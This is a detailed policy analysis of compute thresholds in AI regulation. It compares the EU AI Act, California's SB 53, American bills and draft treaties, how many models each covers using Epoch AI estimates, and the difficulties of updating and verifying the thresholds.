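A large training run is hard to hide from the company that rents out the chips, but its size is easy to keep from everyone else. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 operations or more, and another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out. Its "confident" estimates should be right to within a factor of three, "likely" ones within ten and "speculative" ones within thirty. The European and American thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, so an outsider with a speculative estimate often cannot tell which of the two a model has crossed. Cloud companies could be required to report large runs, but none of the laws now in force that use these thresholds relies on such a requirement.

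The cost of a training run is a better barrier, though it is falling. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost at $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, under assumptions they acknowledge are optimistic. If each chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 35% of peak speed, the figures are $16 million and $160 million. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years, and at that rate a 10^26 run would cost about $80 million by early 2029.

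Neither sum is large for the leading companies. *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and $160 million is less than 2% of that. For a start-up, 10^26 operations is still a serious obstacle, but 10^25 often isn't. These sums are for a fixed amount of compute, though. If the compute required for a given ability falls 3× and hardware gets 1.4× cheaper each year, the price of that ability falls about fourfold a year, so more companies can afford it.

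### Biological models

The argument from scaling laws hardly applies to biology models. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, that the quality of their data matters much more, and that researchers have published little on how these tools scale. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none.

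Small drug-discovery models can still be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites MegaSyn, which researchers modified to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents.

President Biden's order tried to address biological models with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations. The article describes two practical difficulties with such thresholds. Regulators would struggle to check how much of a model's training data was biological, and they would have to decide how much biological data in a mixed training set is enough for the threshold to apply. Separately, if dangerous biological tools need very little compute, a threshold low enough to catch them would cover university laboratories worldwide. A rule based on what the tool is for, or on who can obtain it, seems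 more promising than any compute threshold.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made several of these objections in 2024. According to the summary of her paper in *Beyond Training*, she thought thresholds were shortsighted because they ignore improvements made while a model is answering and assume a stable relationship between training compute and ability that the evidence does not support. She also expected the numbers to become obsolete quickly.

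Heim and Koessler replied the same year. They agreed that she had identified real problems but thought she had misjudged what thresholds are for, since a threshold can be a crude filter if a proper evaluation follows. They also predicted that the link between compute and risk would weaken gradually, and that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

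Hooker has mostly been right about how quickly the relationship between training compute and capability is changing, since DeepSeek's much smaller training run produced a model that overtook Grok 3 within seven months. *Beyond Training* concludes that the idea that training compute determines capability is now "empirically false at the frontier".

Her critique is a weaker objection to using compute as a filter. Epoch AI's database holds more than 3,700 models going back to 1950, and only about 1% were on its list of those at or above 10^25. A threshold near that level spares a regulator from examining thousands of models that could not plausibly match the leaders. Its mistakes fall among the few dozen models closest to it, where correct classification matters most for a testing law.

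### How a fixed line ages

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training budgets grow, including more that are well behind the leaders. As efficiency improves, it also misses models with abilities that used to require much more compute.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold has grown over time. Only two models had exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, and at least 324 probably had by May 2025. The EU's 10^25 threshold covered about two models when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and Epoch AI listed 33 models above it about eighteen months later.

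Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the same growth above 10^26. It estimates the largest training run in each future year from how much the biggest investor will spend on chips, how much computing power a dollar will buy, and how long the run will last. It then assumes other models will be spread below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, adjusts for how many developers are likely to be close to the leader, and draws samples to count the models above a threshold.

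In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6× a year and the number of notable new models grows 18% a year. That gives about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy. Only notable models are included, and a model and its later variants count as one, so a law that treated each variant separately would cover more models.

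The table sets the median forecast beside the fall in required compute, for an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2025.

| Start of | Models above 10^26 (median forecast) | Compute needed if it falls 3× a year | Compute needed if it falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2027 | 30 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 2028 | 80 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

Even at the slower rate, a model with that ability would fall outside the American laws almost immediately and would be about to fall below the EU's threshold in early 2027. The last column is unreliable for 2028 because it assumes that a tenfold yearly gain can continue for three years, but the threshold has a problem even if that assumption is wrong.

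So far the public record is behind the forecast. Only a few models have a published estimate above 10^26, including Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. At 4.6× a year, the largest run should have been around 2 × 10^27 by early 2026, four times the largest known one. Some of the shortfall exists because Epoch AI cannot count what companies don't disclose, but some of it may be real. Transformer quotes an Epoch AI researcher who says that the big companies are spending much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods. Those experiments improve models without making any single run larger, so a threshold based on one model's compute is slow to reflect the gains.

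If the forecast is too high, regulators will have fewer harmless models to deal with. But they will also have less reason to trust the filter, because progress will come from sources it doesn't measure.

### Up or down

Heim and Koessler list better efficiency and signs that more people are trying to misuse AI as reasons to lower a compute threshold. Their reasons to raise it include evidence that models just above it are harmless, the arrival of smaller companies that can barely afford to comply, and better defences in the rest of society.

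In 2026 most of these reasons apply at once. If the Commission raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, it would exempt the weaker models that now have to rebut a presumption, but also any strong model between the two thresholds. If it lowered the threshold to 10^24, it would catch models like DeepSeek's, along with many that nobody worries about. Unless the duty also changes, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

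Some researchers have proposed setting the threshold in effective compute, which multiplies the actual operations by the efficiency gained since some base year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023 terms would then fall automatically in actual operations as efficiency improved. But the rate of improvement is very uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a likely range of 2× to 50× a year, which after three years would put the threshold anywhere between 8 × 10^19 and about 10^24 operations, too wide a range to write into law.

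### Relative compute thresholds

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run. Epoch AI's forecast uses one as an input, counting the models released each year with more than 10% of the largest run's compute. The historical median is three a year. If recent trends continue, there will be 11 in 2030, which a small regulator could handle, compared with a total of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by then. Epoch AI's database uses a different relative threshold, defining a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

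If the EU had set its threshold as a fraction of the largest training run, the threshold would have risen as models grew. Gemini Ultra, the largest model legislators had in view in December 2023, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold they set. A fifth of Grok 4's compute is 10^26, the figure to which Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the Act's own definition, which compares a model with "the most advanced" ones, already implies that the threshold should change as those models do.

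A relative line handles the growing workload but makes the other error worse. If the largest run grows 5× a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls 3× a year, the ratio between the line and the compute needed grows 15-fold every year, compared with threefold for a fixed line. A relative line also lets one company change everybody else's duties. If a laboratory trained a model with 6 × 10^27 operations, a 10% line would jump from 5 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, and Grok 4 would no longer be covered, though it would be no safer. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies treat as a trade secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish the resulting line once a year, but it would have to be able to verify them.

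### Who can change the number

| Rule | Who changes the compute line | Direction | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down | A delegated act, to which neither Parliament nor the member states object |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | Up or down | A new statute, after a yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal regulator | Up only | Rulemaking |
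| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Congress | Up or down | A joint resolution |

The EU's AI Act has the fastest procedure for changing its threshold of any law in force. The Commission can adopt a delegated act, a legal change that legislators have authorised it to make by itself. Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. With a few months of preparation, a new number could apply within a year. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, which would let it cover efficient models without lowering the compute figure. But Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, so someone has to decide to change it, and the figure is still 10^25.

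If the Department of Technology recommends a change in California's yearly review by January 1, 2027, legislators can pass a bill during 2027, and it would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. During that year, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen by a factor of three on the cautious estimate and ten on Epoch AI's best guess. The department therefore has to recommend a threshold that looks too low at the time if it wants the threshold to be right when it takes effect.

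Federal rulemaking is also slow, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them before a rule becomes final. The Commerce Department had almost fifteen months under President Biden's order and got only as far as a proposal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that Congress could shorten the process by authorising interim final rules, which take effect before the agency takes comments. It also cites a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when a law set a definite interval for doing so. Neither change would help the FRONTIER Act cover efficient models, because its regulator is not allowed to lower the threshold, however quickly it can act.

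The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, is the slowest. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president like any other law, so the procedure saves Congress little beyond the drafting.

The more quickly a threshold can be changed, the more worthwhile it is to lobby the people who set it. A company just above the threshold gains a great deal if it rises, while the public loses a little safety that nobody can measure, so lobbying will usually push it up. The FRONTIER Act would institutionalise that bias. Large companies may sometimes gain from pushing the threshold down, which is Sacks's complaint about Anthropic's lower threshold.

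In Europe, the pressure could come through governments. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train and that its successor took about twice that. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would take both models out of the presumption, and France could use its vote in the Council to help block a lower threshold. The Commission would also depend on developers for most of its evidence, since only they know how much compute their models took and how much less the next ones will need.

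## Which models fall under which rule

Two rules that both use the word "frontier" can cover very different sets of models on the same date. No government appears to have published a list of the models its rule covers, so comparing the rules requires outside estimates of training compute. Epoch AI has the most complete estimates.

### How many models are above each line

Reports from 2026 disagree on how many models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. *EU AI Act Systemic Risk* (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026) cites Epoch AI data for April that put 12 models above it. CSIS gives about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 in May. But Epoch AI's own list, which stops in mid-2025, already contains 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that might be.

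The figure of 33 is the most reliable. The list names every model and explains each estimate, and a count of models above a fixed line can fall only if somebody revises the estimates. The figure of 12 may be a count of developers mistaken for a count of models, because the 33 models come from exactly 12 developers. Both low figures might also leave out models without a numerical estimate. Eight of the 33 never had one, and a later Epoch AI table, covering releases up to June 2026, gives no figure for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4, though the earlier list did.

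The later table also has estimates above 10^25 for three newer models: Grok 4, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Together the two sources give 36.

| Developer | Country | At or above 10^25 | Of these, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 9 | 1 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | United States | 6 | 0 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| xAI | United States | 3 | 2 (Grok 3, Grok 4) |
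| Meta | United States | 2 | 0 |
| Inflection AI | United States | 2 | 0 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 0 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei | China | 1 each | 0 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 0 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 36 | 4 |

American companies developed 28 of the 36 models and Chinese companies developed five. No model from outside the United States has a published training compute estimate above 10^26 operations.

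Ten of the 36 have estimates below 2 × 10^25, so an ordinary error could move them across the 10^25 threshold. Inflection-2's developer reported exactly 1.0 × 10^25 operations, but the AI Act's presumption applies only above that number. Epoch AI also included Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it.

The count of models above 10^26 is less certain. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, but the later table puts it at 3.8 × 10^26. The estimate rose sixfold although the model hadn't changed. Epoch AI rated its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" (within a factor of 30 either way) and rates its estimate of 3.5 × 10^26 for Grok 3 only "likely" (within a factor of ten). Taken literally, the error ranges for all four models extend below 10^26.

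A bigger problem is that the later table has no compute estimates for the strongest recent models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the totals of 36 and four are probably well below the true ones. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

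The known figures are even less useful as a guide to what regulators can enforce today because the EU gives models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, a transition period. Of the 36 models, only GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max came out after that date. Nearly all the models whose providers must already comply have no publicly known compute figure.

### Nine models under five rules

The next table shows which rules would have covered nine models if today's rules and the FRONTIER Act bill had been in force when their developers released them. "Yes" and "no" mean that the whole error band is on one side of the threshold, or that another condition determines the answer.

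| Model | Compute estimate | EU presumption | SB 53, basic duties | SB 53, large developer | FRONTIER Act tier | 2026 US framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, US) | None | Almost certainly | Probably | Probably | Probably very large | Probably |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Probably none | Unknown |
| Grok 3 (xAI, US) | 3.5 × 10^26, likely | Yes | Probably | Depends on affiliates | Probably large or higher | Unknown |
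| Veo 3 (Google, US) | None, but thought to be above 10^25 | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, China) | 1.5 × 10^25, speculative | Leaning yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably none | Unlikely |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral, France) | 2.1 × 10^25, likely | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Probably none | Reportedly exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, China) | 9.7 × 10^24, likely | Too close to call | No | No | None | Reportedly exempt |
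| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (DeepSeek, China) | None, but small | No | No | No | None | Reportedly exempt |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale, US) | About 10^24 | No, but designation is possible | No | No | None | Unlikely |

Claude Fable 5 is the easiest model to classify, even though its compute is unpublished. In June 2026 it scored higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index than any earlier model except a version of GPT-5.5 that uses more compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The FRONTIER Act excludes the cost of serving customers, but the company probably meets the Act's highest spending test even if most of the money went on that. The model also fits the reported description of a covered model in the White House framework.

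A rule can cover a developer without covering every model it makes. OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer under California's law because it trained GPT-4.5. But if the estimate for GPT-5 is right, GPT-5 isn't a frontier model under that law, and OpenAI could have released it without a transparency report. European rules would still have required OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5.

Grok 3 is the best-documented model from a laboratory with little revenue. Under SB 53, xAI would have had only the basic duties unless the revenue of its owner's other companies counted. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would probably have reached the second tier even without affiliates. At $2 per chip-hour, renting chips for Grok 3's training run alone would have cost about $560 million, more than half the AI spending that the tier requires over three years.

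The Commission's guidelines treat text-to-video models such as Veo 3 as general-purpose models if they were trained with more than 10^23 operations, so the EU's presumption can apply to them. SB 53 covers only foundation models, and a company could reasonably argue that a video generator isn't general enough to be one.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most troubling model for anyone who relies on compute thresholds. With 3% more training compute, it would exceed the EU's threshold, and its true compute could be anywhere from about 10^24 to about 10^26. The Commission counts private synthetic data and later fine-tuning, so DeepSeek's own figure might well be above the threshold. The model scored 149.7 on the index, higher than all four models with estimates above 10^26. GPT-4.5, with 39 times the compute, scored 137.6. DeepSeek's model came out more than a year later, which explains part of the difference,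 but no American compute threshold would have covered it.

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index and only six to seven months behind the closed models. An exempt model can therefore have roughly the ability that led the government to review a closed one about half a year earlier.

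DeepSeek made the 14-billion-parameter distilled model by further training Alibaba's Qwen 14B on the outputs of its own R1 model. Even if Qwen's original training had used 20 trillion tokens, a generous guess, it would have taken about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. R1's training also took well under 10^25 operations, so the small model can't take on systemic-risk duties from R1 under the Commission's lifecycle rule.

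ESM3, a protein model, would fall under the systemic-risk rules only if the Commission designated it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do so despite the model's low compute, citing its specific types of input and output, which are among the designation criteria. Designation is possible, but not necessarily likely. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model shows "significant generality", then find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The second step is easier if the Commission compares ESM3 with other biology models rather than with Claude.

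### What brings a foreign developer under each law

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. Anthropic would therefore owe the duties even without a European office. A free release also counts if the company makes it in the course of its business, so DeepSeek could be covered without any paying customers in Europe.

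SB 53 contains no such clause. It probably covers a foreign company that sells access to people in California, but a court would have to decide whether publishing weights is enough to bring a company under the law. New York's act requires some activity in the state. Alibaba's revenue is large enough that it would owe the heavier duties in both states once it trained a model above 10^26 operations and offered it there.

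American courts presume that a federal statute governs only conduct inside the United States unless Congress provides otherwise, and this presumption would apply to the FRONTIER Act. A Chinese company that sells access to American customers would probably be covered, while one that trains a model in China and never offers it to Americans probably would not. The June 2026 executive order does not depend on jurisdiction because participation is voluntary, so Mistral could ask the NSA for an assessment but could not be required to.

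One country's rule can also change which models another country's law covers. The American export controls of June 12, 2026, blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. The EU's duties apply when a model is placed on the EU market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days before the controls. If it had launched the model in Europe a week after the US, the controls would have kept it off the EU market and therefore outside the EU's rules.

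### Nested lines and crossing lines

If two rules use only compute, every model covered by the one with the higher threshold is also covered by the other. A frontier model in California, which is above 10^26 operations, is therefore also above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and is presumed to have high-impact capabilities there, provided the developer offers it in both places. Differences in how compute is counted mostly reinforce this, because the Commission includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, which California may leave out. The exception is a model whose developer successfully rebuts the EU presumption.

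Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold also leaves one group inside the other. SB 53's large frontier developers, for example, are a subset of its frontier developers. But two rules with different compute thresholds and different financial tests can each cover developers that the other leaves out. Anthropic's proposed framework would cover the coding-tool firm, which has $600 million of revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, while SB 53 does not. SB 53's basic duties cover a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI, while Anthropic's framework would not.

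Neither rule is stricter in every case, though Anthropic's has the lower compute line. The same is true of California's law and the FRONTIER Act, which share a compute line but have different revenue tests. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $200 million on AI is "large" in California but in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act. A company that earns $30 million and spends $500 million is not "large" in California but is in a higher tier of the FRONTIER Act.

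Designation doesn't follow this nesting, since it can apply to a model at any level of compute. The Commission could designate ESM3 at 10^24, and the NSA could designate a model at 5 × 10^24 that is good at hacking while passing over one at 5 × 10^26 that isn't.

### Measuring the overlap

The overlap between two rules A and B is the number of models that both cover, divided by the number that at least one covers:

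overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Statisticians call this the Jaccard index. It is 1 if the rules cover the same models and 0 if they have none in common. When rule B covers every model that rule A covers, the index is the number of models under A divided by the number under B.

The overlap between the EU's presumption and California's compute line is 4 / 36, or about 11%, among known models. Models with unpublished compute could change this a lot. If 20 recent ones were all above 10^26, the overlap would be 24 / 56, or 43%. Adding models above both lines always raises the figure, so the two laws will look more alike as the leading companies' training runs grow.

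The second pair compares the EU's compute threshold with a capability rule. No law uses Epoch AI's index, but suppose a rule covered every model that scores at least 145 on it, roughly what the leading models scored in spring 2025. At least 43 models in the later Epoch AI table would qualify, counting variants such as "Pro" and "mini" separately. Thirty are American, 13 are Chinese and none is European, but the EU's compute threshold covers both of Mistral's large models.

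Comparing the 43 models with the 36 above the EU's line gives this:

- Four are above both lines: GPT-5, Grok 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Five meet the capability test and are probably below 10^25: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and o4-mini.
- Thirty-four meet the capability test and have no published compute figure.

Together, the rules cover 75 models. If none of the 34 is above 10^25, the overlap is 4 / 75, or 5%. If all of them are, it is 38 / 75, or 51%. The true figure is probably closer to 51%, since most of the 34 come from the companies with the largest budgets.

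Even in the best case, the two rules agree on only half the models, mainly because a model that crosses the compute threshold stays covered. That threshold still covers 32 models that score below 145 or have no score, including GPT-4 from 2023. A regulator who mainly wants to test new models needn't worry about these, but one who wants to keep reassessing old models has to decide which of the 32 are still worth reassessing.

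### Two countries with the same pledge

Suppose France and South Korea both promise to "test frontier models before release", and each uses the threshold already in its law. France's promise would cover models starting at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. South Korea's would start at 10^26 FLOP and cover only models that also meet its law's conditions on technology and risk.

Of all known models, the French pledge covers 36 and the South Korean pledge covers at most four. South Korean officials said in January 2026 that theirs covered none.

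A promise to test before release can only help with models that haven't come out yet, so the number of new releases is a better measure. Between July 2025 and June 2026, developers released three models with published compute estimates above 10^25: Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max. Only Grok 4 was above 10^26. They also released the 34 high-scoring models with no compute figure. The French pledge would therefore have covered between 3 and 37 of these releases, and the South Korean one between 0 and 35. The upper limits are too high, because a few of the 34 are small models.

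If 15 of the 34 models were above 10^26 and another ten were between the two thresholds, France would have tested 28 models and South Korea at most 16. But the published figures are also consistent with a gap of two models, or of more than thirty. A voter, a journalist or a minister in the other country could not tell which gap was correct, even after reading both legal texts. The two governments would also rely on the developers for the answer.

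### One common compute line

The simplest fix is for countries to adopt the same threshold. If South Korea moved to 10^25 and dropped its extra conditions, the two pledges would cover the same models, except those sold in only one of the countries.

Two countries could write 10^25 into their laws and still disagree on whether, for instance, private synthetic data counts. They would also need to agree on counting rules, either the Commission's or new ones.

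A common threshold would also still depend on developers' own figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. The signatories pointed out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

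Governments could also make a rough check by asking who has enough chips to reach a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 order, as Ansari describes it, required cloud companies to report clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal networking. At 35% of peak speed, a cluster with that capacity reaches 10^25 operations in a little over three days and 10^26 in about a month. A list of such clusters would show which companies could have passed the threshold, but not what anyone trained on them.

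Another objection to a single shared threshold is that any mistake in it applies everywhere. If every country used a compute threshold of 10^25, DeepSeek-V4-Pro might be exempt from testing in all of them. If some countries used compute and others used capability, a model that one rule missed could still be covered by another, though developers would have to check every rule separately.

### Published lists of covered models

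Countries could keep their different thresholds and publish the names of the models they cover, with the reason for each. Anyone could then calculate the overlap between the countries' rules without estimates. The list that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish would do this for the EU, and competitors and researchers would easily notice a missing model.

The main difficulty with publishing model names is timing. A developer in the EU may have to notify the Commission before training begins, and publishing the name then would alert rivals to the product months in advance. The Commission could avoid this by listing a model on its release date, but outsiders couldn't check a promise of pre-release testing until after the release.

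The American government would instead object that if the NSA named the models it had designated, foreign intelligence services would learn which ones it considers good at hacking. They could probably guess this from public benchmarks, though, and the agency could publish the list after the models are released, without their scores.

A list also contains only what an authority knows. If a developer wrongly reports 9.9 × 10^24 operations, that error keeps its model off the list as well as out of testing. Lists would be more useful if one body collected them from several countries and asked why a model appeared on one and not another. A Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body proposed by Canada, might be well suited to this, and the letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to support it.

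### A low line followed by a shared screening test

Countries could also share a two-stage scheme in which models above a low compute threshold, say 10^24 FLOP, take a common screening test to decide which of them get a full evaluation. This would cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the Kimi models and perhaps ESM3, which is almost exactly at the threshold.

In May 2025, Epoch AI counted 324 models above 10^23 operations, of which it classes 156 as notable. Testing all 324 at $50,000 each would cost about $16 million, roughly the price of one training run of 10^25 operations, so the workload looks manageable. But Epoch AI warns that its data miss many smaller models, and it thinks the number of published models at that level could be four times its projections.

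Countries would find it much harder to agree on the test than to pay for it. CSIS finds that American bills concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and that most also cover loss of control over AI. The EU adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Even with a shared threshold and procedure, a model that is excellent at political persuasion but poor at chemistry could need a full evaluation in the EU and none in the US.

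Governments could limit the common test to the risks on everybody's list, which are cyber and weapons abilities. But the American cyber benchmark is classified, so other governments would have to trust its results, build their own version or persuade Washington to share it. Close allies might get access, but China almost certainly wouldn't, and 13 of the 43 high-scoring models are Chinese.

### The thresholds in draft treaties

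Researchers who have drafted international agreements on AI have already had to choose common thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements and ways to verify them. Four give compute thresholds: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

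| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Training prohibited above | Known models above the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | All 36 above 10^25, and many smaller ones |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10^25 | 36 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | None |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | None |

The compute thresholds range from 10^22 to 10^27, a factor of 100,000, but much of that spread arises because they trigger different duties. A threshold for monitoring can sensibly be far lower than one for banning training. Even so, the thresholds for bans alone differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues would have banned the training of GPT-4, while Miotti and colleagues would have let xAI train Grok 4, the largest known run, if it had a licence.

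The licensing thresholds are the ones relevant to a testing pledge, and two of the three are set at 10^25. That matches the EU's figure and is a plausible starting point for negotiations. The match isn't independent evidence that 10^25 is the right number, because the drafters all knew the AI Act.

Low compute thresholds in a treaty are hard to enforce against a government or company that hides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs of a data centre disappear as it gets smaller. The table also shows how long each size of facility would take to cross three thresholds, assuming chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 running at 35% of peak speed.

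| Chips | Power | Appearance from outside | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 11 months | 9 years | 91 years |

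Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and none below. Inspectors could therefore hope to find a hidden facility that could perform 10^26 operations in a year, but one that performs 10^24 in a month could look like a hospital. They stress that the 10 MW figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that active concealment could hide facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

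They are more hopeful about tracking new chips from the factory, because so few companies make them. TSMC produces almost all the most advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Tracking would still work at a low threshold, but it would not cover chips already sold. They cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and they estimate that roughly a million of the rest are truly unaccounted for.

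Hidden data centres are a much smaller worry for a testing pledge than for a ban. A company that wants to sell a model has to reveal that the model exists, and regulators can then ask how it was trained or test it themselves. Training a model in secret and never releasing it breaks a treaty like Scher's, but a pledge to test models before release doesn't cover it.
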